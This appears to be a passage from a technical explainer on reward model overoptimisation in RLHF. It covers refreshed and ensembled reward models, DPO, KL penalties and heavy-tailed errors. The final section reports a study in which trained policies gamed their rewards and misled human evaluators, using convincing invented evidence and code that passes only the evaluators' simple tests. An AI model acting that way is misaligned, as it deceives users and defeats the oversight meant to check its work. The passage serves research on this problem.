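Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran such rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. The gold reward model had 7 billion. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions and the gold model chose between them. The team then fitted a new reward model and trained a policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They repeated most versions with eight random seeds and varied three choices:

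| Choice in each round | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to fit the reward model | Latest round; all rounds; a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds worked best |
| Reward given to the policy | Latest reward model; mean or minimum of all so far; one model with their averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models; mean and minimum improved most with larger ones |
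| Starting point of the policy | Fine-tuned model; previous policy; a point in between | The fine-tuned model was the most reliable |

The gold reward of first-round policies fell below zero beyond a distance of about 200 nats. For fourth-round policies that had restarted from the fine-tuned model, it stayed above zero at similar distances, regardless of how the team had combined the comparisons.

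Using all the comparisons gave the reward model four times as much data by the fourth round, which explains part of its advantage. But reward models fitted to the same amount of data as the first one, all from the latest round, also did much better than it, so fresh comparisons helped in themselves. The first reward model may have been unusually easy to improve on, because it had about 1,000 comparisons, and reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiment learned very little from fewer than 2,000.

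Starting each round from the previous round's policy worked badly. In one version, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Its outputs had also become less varied, so there were fewer alternatives for reinforcement learning to select from. Starting from a point between the previous round's initial and final weights improved results steadily on average, but the runs that had gone furthest wrong did not recover. Wolf and colleagues note that Anthropic's team also restarted from the same model each time.

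The k-round formula describes a policy that resumes training where it stopped. The design that worked best instead trains a new policy from the start each round, using a better reward model. However, the experiment isn't a fair test of the formula, because each round ran for the full 6,000 steps, while every round in the worked example ends well before its peak.

For most designs, the gains shrank after the third round. By then the proxy and gold scores had moved closer together, so there was less error left to correct. Every design still showed some overoptimisation after four rounds.

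### Refreshing with fewer new labels

Human labels are the main cost of refreshing a reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) avoids collecting more by refitting the reward model to the original comparisons in several stages, using importance weighting to favour outputs that the current policy is likely to produce. The policy reached a higher final reward than with standard PPO, which levelled off early. But reweighting can't supply judgements on kinds of output that are missing from the data.

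*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between updating the policy and the reward model, with two policy updates and one reward model update in each round. Both models were still improving in the second round. To avoid overfitting, the method does not simply continue fine-tuning the previous round's models, which fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that policies do better when they restart.

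### When refreshing reinforces an error

Refreshing the reward model normally corrects its errors because people reject the outputs that exploit them. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that refreshing can also make the errors worse. Developers train the next reward model on the policy's outputs, so the policy influences its own future reward, and standard reinforcement learning ignores this influence. The paper uses "alignment collapse" for the resulting cycle, in which the policy exploits a weakness in the reward model and produces data that reinforce it.

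In a small simulation with a known true reward, the policy first moved towards the best behaviour and then drifted away, even though the team kept updating the reward model. Each update used only the 50 most recent samples. This collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and enlarging the model could make standard refreshing work much better. A small model may have to lose accuracy on older behaviour to fit the latest samples.

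The proposed correction adds a term to each output's reward for the effect that output would have on the next reward model. In a simplified version, for a reward model trained on numerical ratings, the term is

−(score − true value) × sensitivity

where sensitivity measures how strongly the score responds to changes in the reward model's weights. An overrated output loses reward and an underrated one gains it. In its exact form, the term favours any output whose label would raise the scores of the policy's outputs in general, whether or not they deserve it, so the simplification matters.

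Developers don't know the true value, so the team also tested a version that uses the last refit to estimate the error. If the refit lowered an output's score, this version treats the output as still overrated and lowers its reward further.

In the language-model test, a frozen Llama model with 1 billion parameters simulated the human whose preferences were used. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight answers and trained on the one with the highest corrected score. Another language model then compared the finished policies on 817 questions. The version that used the simulated human's preferences to calculate the correction beat standard refreshing by 440 to 256, with 121 ties. The version without that information also beat standard refreshing, by 242 to 201, with 374 ties.

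The first result is weaker evidence than it appears, because that version consulted the simulated human when choosing between answers and the standard method did not. The second result is more relevant to developers, but the evidence for it is weak. The reported test was only for an improvement, and it gave a 2.9% probability of a result at least this favourable by chance. A test for a difference in either direction would give 5.7%. In both versions, the team trained only the reward model's final layer, which limited how well the model could adapt.

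### Averaging several reward models

Reward models trained on the same comparisons can give different scores to a policy's outputs. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that training a policy against one reward model may not raise the policy's score under another. An ensemble, which combines several reward models, should therefore be harder to exploit than any single member.

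Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores of five reward models. The first takes their mean and the second their minimum. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement, the variance of the five scores multiplied by a coefficient. The example below uses 0.5, the coefficient that worked best for best-of-n:

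| Output | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Minimum | Mean less half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 7 | 2.2 | 1 | −0.7 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 3, 1 | 2.6 | 1 | 2.3 |

One reward model scores B much higher than the other models do. This raises B's mean above A's, but B still ranks below A under the minimum and the variance penalty. The minimum also rejects C because of one low score, while the variance penalty still ranks C first.

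The five reward models started from the same pretrained model and used the same training data. They differed only in the random initial values of the final layer and the order of the comparisons. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the gold model was the one Wolf and colleagues later used. In half of the experiments, the team reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

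For best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, all three rules improved the final gold reward over an average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The mean led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, while the minimum and the variance penalty showed none in either case.

With PPO, taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalising its variance reduced overoptimisation but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it while barely reducing gold reward. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably. The two ensemble rules still helped when the reward models were nearly as large as the policy, so an ensemble has benefits that a larger reward model alone does not provide. However, the ensemble has to score every output five times.

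### Errors that every member shares

Suppose all five reward models have learned to reward length, and each gives a padded answer a score of 4. The answer's mean and minimum scores are both 4, and the variance is zero, so it beats A, B and C under every rule.

Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, like those of Coste and colleagues. Separate pretraining worked better, and both kinds outperformed single reward models. But even separately pretrained members had learned some of the same mistakes, and policies exploited them.

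Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how quickly shared errors limit the benefit of adding members. If J reward models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean has variance

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Averaging five reward models with uncorrelated errors reduces the variance to a fifth of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to three-fifths, and adding more models can't bring it below half. In one of the paper's tests, four models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

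Disagreement between ensemble members can't reveal the part of the error that they all share. If every member overrates an answer by 2 points, their scores are the same as if the answer were 2 points better and every member were right. To distinguish the two cases, developers need evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a human check or a program that verifies the answer.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why averaging reward models helps. If the averaged score is close to the gold reward on the starting model's outputs, the gain from training carries over to the gold reward. The result is useful only if averaging brings the score that close, and errors shared by the reward models can prevent this.

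Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles on school mathematics problems, where a program could check the answers. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 problems, and five reward models chose among them. At least one solution was correct for about 37% of the problems. The best single reward model, which the team had picked on separate problems, chose a correct solution for 7.5% of them. Using the mean score of all five raised this to 10%, and using the minimum or the variance penalty raised it to 10.8%. The differences between the mean and the other rules are too small to be reliable. With a stronger generator or many more samples, the differences might be clearer, as they were for Coste and colleagues.

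Models from different developers can also fail together. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using four language models from different families as evaluators, one of which was the model in training. The reward was the average log-probability they gave to "Yes" when evaluating a solution. This reward was smoother than one from a single evaluator, and accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept increasing. These evaluators were not reward models fitted to comparisons, and the policy could influence one of them directly because it was evaluating its own work. The other three evaluators were frozen, but including them did not prevent the decline.

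### How DPO removes the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the exact solution of the usual training objective. The best policy gives each output a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. Suppose that the reference model finds A and B equally likely, A scores 1 point more than B, and β is 0.5. The best policy then makes A about 7.4 times as likely as B, since exp(2) is 7.4.

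The same relation works in reverse. If a policy makes A 7.4 times as likely as B, it acts as though A scored 1 point more. Any policy therefore implies a difference in score between two outputs:

implied difference = β × (change for A − change for B)

For each output, DPO takes the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. The difference between these values for two outputs implies a difference in reward, which DPO puts into the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Training then adjusts the policy until its probabilities predict the labellers' choices. The policy doesn't have to generate any outputs during training.

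With β = 0.1, a gap of 1 point requires the winner's change in log-probability to exceed the loser's by 10 nats. If each output has 50 tokens, this could mean making each token of the winner about 10% more likely and each token of the loser about 10% less likely. For the same gap, a smaller β requires larger changes, so it allows the policy to move further from the reference model.

### Decline within one pass over the data

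*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. The variants replace the logistic loss with other functions of the same implied reward difference. The team trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each with seven values of β, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset.

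With all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. Policies with a weak constraint often did best after seeing only 25% of the comparisons and got worse during the rest of the first pass, so repeated training on the same examples can't explain the decline. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. IPO deteriorated less than the other two methods, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no overoptimisation.

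For a given model size, neither the loss nor the accuracy with which the policy's implied scores predicted preferences was clearly related to the quality of its summaries, so the decline could not be detected from these usual training statistics. The evidence for the exact shape of the decline is weaker than the evidence that it happens, because a simple quadratic curve in d, the form Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-n, fitted the win rates about as well as the law for reinforcement learning.

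### A fixed dataset in place of a fixed model

DPO has no separate score for a policy to exploit, but the comparisons still don't determine what the policy should do with other outputs. Suppose the data contain two comparisons between outputs A and B, and each wins one. The reference model gives A and B equal probability, and a third output, C, does not appear in the data. The loss is lowest whenever the policy also gives A and B equal probability. A policy that writes each of them half the time does this, but so does one that writes C almost every time and splits the remaining probability equally between A and B.

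The team also trained a small network on a single comparison between two sequences of choices. With all three methods, both sequences became less probable during training, and the network put substantial probability on sequences not in the data. For language models, even a large dataset covers a tiny share of possible responses, so the policy can shift probability towards many more outputs that nobody has judged.

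Standard DPO replaces the frozen reward model with a fixed dataset. The comparisons are collected before training begins, and the loss includes no judgement of the policy's current outputs. PPO does score those outputs, although the scores can be wrong. DPO is also still affected by labellers' mistakes and the problems of pooling their choices, because it fits the same kind of comparisons as a reward model, using the same formula.

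Developers can collect new comparisons of the policy's outputs and continue DPO on them, which is another form of refreshing. The benefit depends on who or what judges the outputs. The creative writing experiments in the previous section used DPO this way with fixed judges, and overoptimisation still occurred.

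## What the penalty for drifting can and cannot prevent

PPO and DPO are both meant to find the policy that best balances reward against drift from the reference model. Lambert reports that most RLHF systems in 2026 still used a KL penalty to limit drift, while other restraints tended to last only one generation of models. Deriving the exact solution that DPO starts from shows what the penalty protects against.

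### Solving the objective

For one prompt, let p be the policy's probability of writing an output, q the reference model's probability and r the output's score. The expected reward and the KL divergence are both averages over the policy's outputs, so the objective is the average of

r − β ln(p / q)

Since r equals β ln(exp(r/β)), the two terms combine into

−β ln( p / (q × exp(r/β)) )

The products q × exp(r/β) do not usually add up to 1 over all outputs. Calling their sum Z and dividing by it gives proper probabilities:

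p* = q × exp(r/β) / Z

The whole objective then becomes

β ln Z − β × KL(policy, p*)

Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when the policy equals p*.

Because the score only multiplies the reference model's probability, an output with zero probability under that model stays at zero. But language models give almost every text some tiny probability, so a high enough score can make nearly any text common.

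### A Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this formula has the form of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence. The reference model gives the prior, or the probabilities before seeing the evidence. The factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and p* is the revised distribution.

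The coefficient β sets how strongly the labellers' preferences count as evidence. In the Bradley–Terry model, exp(r_A − r_B) is the odds that a labeller prefers A to B. With β = 1, the best policy's odds of producing A rather than B are the reference model's odds multiplied by the labellers' odds. With β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds by the labellers' odds ten times, as if ten independent groups of labellers had all reported the same result.

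Without the penalty, the best policy would always write the output with the highest score. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward model and a policy that had explored every possible output. They link it to the repetitive, less fluent text that researchers saw after reinforcement learning in translation, dialogue and code generation.

The Bayesian reading separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. To stop a chatbot from cursing, for example, a developer could define a target that gives zero probability to outputs with a curse and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. The developer can reach this target without training, by sampling outputs from the original model and discarding any that contain a curse. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same equivalence to simulate reinforcement learning for black-box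 agents, whose weights a developer cannot change.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on how to choose settings such as β. A low β also counts one reward model's score many times, although repeating a score adds no evidence.

### From a slight preference to near-certainty

Suppose the reference model writes A and B equally often and 60% of labellers prefer A. The labellers then favour A by 1.5 to 1, and the best policy's odds of writing A rather than B are 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. The table also shows a preference of 51%, the example used in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024).

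| β | Share of A when 60% prefer it | Share of A when 51% prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 69% |
| 0.02 | Over 99.9999% | 88% |
| No penalty | 100% | 100% |

OpenAI used 0.05 for its Reddit summaries and 0.02 for InstructGPT.

The penalty does so little to stop a policy from dropping an answer because doing so moves the policy only a short distance from the reference model. If the reference model writes A and B equally often, a policy that writes only A is just 0.69 nats away from it. With β = 0.05, the penalty for this is 0.03 points of reward, while switching from an even split to A alone gains 0.20 points. With β = 1, the penalty would be 0.69 points, which is more than the switch gains.

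RLHF uses the direction of the KL divergence that averages over the policy's own outputs, so an output that the policy has stopped writing adds nothing to the average. Lambert contrasts this with the opposite direction, which averages over the reference model's outputs and penalises the policy for neglecting them. In that direction, the divergence would be infinite if the policy gave any of those outputs zero probability.

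Strong optimisation also magnifies errors in combining labellers' preferences. Halpern and colleagues note that a small difference in scores can shift a large amount of probability, so an error that looks minor in the reward model can become a major one in the policy.

### When the reference model outweighs the labellers

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for policies that virtually disregard minority preferences. They attribute it mainly to the reference model, not to a low β. Even with β = 1 and a perfect reward model, the trained policy's odds of writing response A rather than B are the reference model's odds multiplied by the labellers' odds of preferring A. If the reference model writes A 10% of the time and B 90%, and 60% of labellers prefer A, the trained policy writes A only 14% of the time.

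To see how lopsided reference models are in practice, the team generated two responses to each prompt with the openly released language models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and compared the responses' probabilities. One response was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward models' predicted preferences were much more even. The team suspects that length is partly responsible, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of one half, a 20-token text is about a million times as probable as a 40-token text.

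This comparison probably overstates the effect on opinions. A view can be worded in many ways, and longer answers allow more wordings. If the longer answer had a million equally probable variants, the policy would express both views about equally often. For more direct evidence, Xiao and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models often gave the dominant opinion a probability of over 99%.

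Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of −ln p, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability widely. The best policy is then proportional to exp(r), so it matches the labellers' preferences and no longer depends on the reference model. But the bonus also rewards putting probability on meaningless text. With OPT-1.3B, perplexity rose from about 7 under the ordinary penalty to 2,344. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so its output was close to gibberish.

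The team therefore applied the bonus only to responses to which the reference model assigns reasonably high probability, and kept the usual penalty for the rest. They measured how far the policy's relative probabilities for two responses differed from the reward model's predictions. The gap fell from 2.23 to 1.57 nats for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. This measure treats the reward model's predictions as the correct preferences, so any error in the reward model also affects the measured gap.

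### Is concentration a fault?

A developer may reply that training is meant to concentrate the policy on better answers. If A is better and 40% of labellers misjudged it, a policy that writes A 98% of the time improves on the labellers. Korbak and colleagues concede that there is a case for caring only about the single best output in translation or summarisation.

The reply has some merit even when labellers disagree because their tastes differ. If 60% of users prefer answer A, 40% prefer answer B, and each user sees one answer, a policy that always writes A gives 60% of users the answer they prefer. A policy that writes A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time does so for only 52% of users (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), because it assigns the answers at random.

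Variety matters when someone looks at more than one output. Two answers from the policy with the 60–40 split differ 48% of the time, whereas two from the 98.3% policy differ about 3% of the time. A writer asking for alternative story ideas would notice the difference, as would a safety team using a model to invent many different attacks. Best-of-n sampling gains nothing if all n outputs are the same. The spread of a model's answers can also indicate how uncertain it is, but a policy that has collapsed onto one answer appears certain regardless of the evidence.

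The reply also depends on the score being right. If B is actually better and the reward model scores it lower, people have a chance to notice B and prefer it when the policy still writes it 40% of the time, but they rarely get that chance when the policy writes it less than 2% of the time.

### Variety in trained models

All these calculations describe the ideal policy. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured what happens in actual training. They compared supervised fine-tuning, best-of-16 sampling and PPO on 7-billion-parameter Llama models. The two tasks were summarising Reddit posts, using comparisons that OpenAI had collected, and following general instructions.

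To measure variety, the team drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. They counted distinct word sequences, correcting for length, and used another model to judge how similar the summaries were in meaning. On both measures, the PPO policy's summaries of the same post were much less varied than the fine-tuned model's. A third measure, based on contradictions between summaries, showed no meaningful difference.

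Summaries of different posts also became somewhat more alike. Best-of-16 also used a reward model but did not reduce variety on the first two measures, so the reward model alone cannot explain the loss. The team found no clear differences in variety for general instructions, possibly because the measures suit short texts and those answers were longer. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* adds that the variety of a model's next-token predictions is distinct from the variety of its complete outputs, and that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently.

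In return, RLHF improved performance on unfamiliar inputs. GPT-4 judged the PPO policies better than the fine-tuned models on both the original tasks and new ones, with the clearest advantage on instructions with several dependent steps. The evidence is weaker for summaries, where the new task was summarizing news articles. In a check on 25 articles per model, GPT-4 preferred the PPO policy's summary to the reference 24% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 8% of the time, but human judges preferred each model's summary to the reference 30% of the time.

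According to the formula, a higher penalty coefficient β keeps the policy closer to the fine-tuned model, whose outputs are more varied. But when Kirk and colleagues raised β, the outputs for each post became less varied, and performance generally fell too. They do not explain why. The formula describes the best possible policy, and PPO may produce quite a different one, so developers cannot count on a stronger penalty to preserve variety.

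### How much reward a given drift can buy

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that during RLHF the reward model's score rose almost in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. This is expected when the policy has changed little, because the score and the square root of the divergence then both grow in proportion to the change. They inferred that most of RLHF training stays within this range. They also guessed that the relationship might set an upper limit on the reward at a given divergence, and hoped that regularities like this could help to detect unexpected behaviour during training.

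The exact solution gives such a line for the ideal policy if the scores of the reference model's outputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The ideal policy then gains σ²/β points of reward at a distance of σ²/(2β²) nats, which matches the limit given earlier of √(2K) standard deviations for K nats. If σ is 1 point, the gain is 2 points at 2 nats, 4 at 8 nats and 6 at 18 nats. This does not explain why PPO, which need not follow the ideal path, also produces a nearly straight line, and Korbak and colleagues list this pattern among those their Bayesian account does not yet explain.

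With σ = 1, a β of 0.05 would put the ideal policy 200 nats from the reference model. OpenAI's final summarisation policies, trained with that coefficient, were 14 and 18 nats away. Real scores may not stay normally distributed as far out as 200 nats, but training can clearly end long before the penalty stops the policy from drifting further. This fits the view in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that explicit penalties change little compared with stopping early.

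### Errors with heavy tails

The limit on the gain depends on how rare extreme scores are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that there is no limit for some kinds of error.

They treat the proxy reward as the sum of true value and an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth is heavy-tailed. If two random people together own a billion dollars, one of them almost certainly owns nearly all of it. Height is not heavy-tailed, and if two people have an exceptionally large combined height, both are probably tall.

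The proof moves a little probability onto very rare, hugely overscored outputs. Giving outputs that score above a high threshold t a total probability of 10/t yields a gain of at least 10 points. All other outputs keep their relative probabilities. The resulting KL divergence is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of the factor by which it increased. The table compares a heavy tail, where the chance of scoring above t is 1/t³, with a light one, where it is exp(−t).

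| Threshold t | New share of outputs above t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the drift required shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises, and the same would happen for a gain of 1,000 points. With the light tail, this method always requires about 10 nats of drift, and even the method that drifts least requires 7.6.

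In the last row, 99.9% of the policy's outputs are as good as before. If true value is light-tailed, changing the other 0.1% cannot noticeably raise its average. The policy therefore gets an enormous proxy reward with almost no penalty and no real improvement, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. Raising β does not help, because for a heavy-tailed reward the sum Z in the exact solution is infinite at every β, so no best policy exists.

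When errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, the penalty works, and the best policy's average true value keeps rising as β falls. If true value is unbounded, that average rises without limit. The team found the same division between light and heavy tails for a policy that accepts only outputs above a score threshold. As the threshold rises, average true value grows without limit under slightly stricter versions of the light-tail condition, but returns to its starting level when errors are heavy-tailed.

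The theorem shows that such policies exist but not that training would find them. With the heavy tail in the table, the starting policy would score above 10,000 once in a trillion outputs, so a run of 1 million episodes would almost certainly not include one. Kwa and colleagues themselves think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow, in which case true value could also rise. They are more worried about runs that hold the KL divergence near a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. At a fixed divergence, a policy can still raise its reward by making rare errors more extreme, even if its ordinary answers get worse.

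### Tests on real reward models

The team then examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. The Llama texts are the more relevant test because they resemble what a real policy would write.

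Samples rarely reach the far end of a tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored only a few points, and its probability under Llama was around exp(−1,340). A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points. This is the opposite of the proof's pattern, although a stronger search might find worse cases.

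These results suggest that heavy tails did not cause the overoptimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments, though OpenAI's reward models may have differed from the open ones. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely cause is that errors depend on true value. In their example, the error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of quality. Mediocre outputs get errors in both directions, while very good and very bad outputs get none. As the score threshold rises, the accepted outputs are increasingly mediocre ones whose errors raised their scores, which a penalty on distance does not distinguish from good ones, and the average true value falls back to zero.

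### Other restraints and the search for variety

A bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, because no output can then have an enormous score. But bounding can distort the goal when real outcomes are heavy-tailed. For example, if a trading program's reward stops changing beyond a fixed profit or loss, the program gets no extra reward for a larger profit and no extra penalty for a larger loss.

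Xiao and colleagues show that replacing KL divergence with any of a family of other distance measures does not remove the reference model's bias. DPO can also make both answers in a comparison less probable, and for this Lambert describes an added term that rewards the policy for raising the absolute probability of the winning answer.

Reinforcement learning may also limit drift without any penalty. In a 2025 experiment by Chu and colleagues, discussed by Lambert, models learned to navigate with directions such as "north" and then had to use directions such as "left". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%. In 2026, Shenfeld and colleagues proposed that reinforcement learning tends to find the solutions to a new task that are closest to the original model. The KL divergence on the new task accounted for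 96% of the variation in how much models forgot their earlier skills. KL divergence may therefore be a better guide to forgetting than to variety or to errors in the reward.

Some recent projects train models directly for diversity. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) uses reinforcement learning with both diversity and quality as goals, and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) has the same goals but uses mode-conditioned reinforcement learning. Both goals are necessary, because random text is extremely varied but useless. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) also covers the two together.

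Models can still lose variety in their answers when automatic checks replace the reward model. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) studies this loss. If a mathematics problem has several valid solutions and each earns a reward of 1, the reward does not favour keeping more than one of them.

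## Answers that convince evaluators without being correct

Developers use KL penalties, ensembles and refitted reward models to limit the errors that a reward model adds to people's judgements, but none of these corrects errors in the judgements themselves. If labellers regularly prefer persuasive wrong answers to plain correct ones, the policy gets rewarded for being persuasive. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object was an early example.

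### How approval can rise while accuracy stays flat

Suppose that evaluators accept 90% of correct answers, whatever their style. They catch 70% of errors in plainly written answers but only 40% in confidently written ones. For a policy that is right half the time, 100 answers give these results:

| Style | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Approval | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
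|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 60% | 75% |
| Confident | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 75% | 60% |

The confident style raises approval by 15 points without changing accuracy. To gain as much in the plain style, the policy would have to raise its accuracy from 50% to 75%. A confident policy that is always wrong gets 60% approval, the same as a plain one that is right half the time.

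A confident style also weakens the incentive to be right. Correct answers are 60 percentage points more likely than wrong ones to win approval in the plain style, but only 30 points more likely in the confident style.

Asking more people can make this worse. If three evaluators judge each answer independently and the majority decides, they catch 78% of plain errors but only 35% of confident ones. A majority vote improves on one person's judgement only when that person is more likely to be right than wrong.

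### An experiment with timed evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF has this effect on real people. They chose two tasks with known correct answers:

- Reading. The policy gets a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and two possible answers. It chooses one and argues for it.
- Programming. The policy writes a Python program to solve a problem. The program counts as correct only if it passes every unit test, a check that runs it on a given input. Each problem has 34 tests on average.

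The team fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter model for each of the two tasks on examples, then trained both with PPO. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on general votes by Chatbot Arena users and the other on people's judgements of answers and arguments in this task.

For programming, the team had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they based the reward on how people check programs. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the policy got a reward of 1 if its program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators. True correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49.

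The final evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had the passage and three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Each group judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions, without knowing which model had written them, and earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
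|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policies' accuracy hardly changed. The values in the last column, which covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, rose by about 24 points for reading and 18 for programming. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

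Carelessness doesn't explain the increase in mistakes. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the policy was trained, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes when judging the trained policy's answers, so a few gullible people can't account for the increase either.

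Rewarding true correctness instead raised accuracy and made the policies mislead evaluators much less. This suggests that the problem came from the imperfect rewards, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### How the answers changed

On the reading task, the models invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Evaluators found the trained model's invented evidence more convincing than the starting model's, which was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The trained model also chose real quotations that seemed to support the wrong answer. Its arguments were more consistent, while the starting model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other.

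The trained policy's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Evaluators struggled to follow them and relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one published pair, the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the first one an evaluator wrote. The trained policy's program passed only 26.8% of the full set but all of the evaluator's tests.

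The policy could learn this without intending to deceive, because it was rewarded for handling simple inputs and evaluators mostly tested simple inputs too.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the incorrect programs from the model's internal activations. Their method did little better than chance on the RLHF policy, though a similar one had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

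### A dispute over the reading task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that bugs may have produced much of this result. They inspected the code and found that both reward models scored answers to reading questions without being given the passage, so the scores could not reflect whether an argument matched the text. The policy received only a shortened passage, which for about 86 to 88% of questions did not contain enough information to find the answer.

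A policy in that position can learn to sound right even though it can seldom learn to be right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then supplied the full passage to both the policy and the general reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the policy give its reasons before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. With the new model but the old restrictions on information, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell while the reward rose. The starting model therefore matters, but access to the passage accounted for most of the gain.

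Wen and colleagues replied that the information was missing by design, because people with limited time cannot check a long text either. But their paper did not mention these restrictions and presented the set-up as ordinary RLHF.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the measurements on people, so their critique doesn't overturn them. But the reading experiment is better evidence about training where the reward cannot reflect whether an answer is correct than about RLHF in general. In the worked example, being correct still raised a confident answer's approval by 30 points. In the reading experiment, the gain from being correct was probably close to zero.

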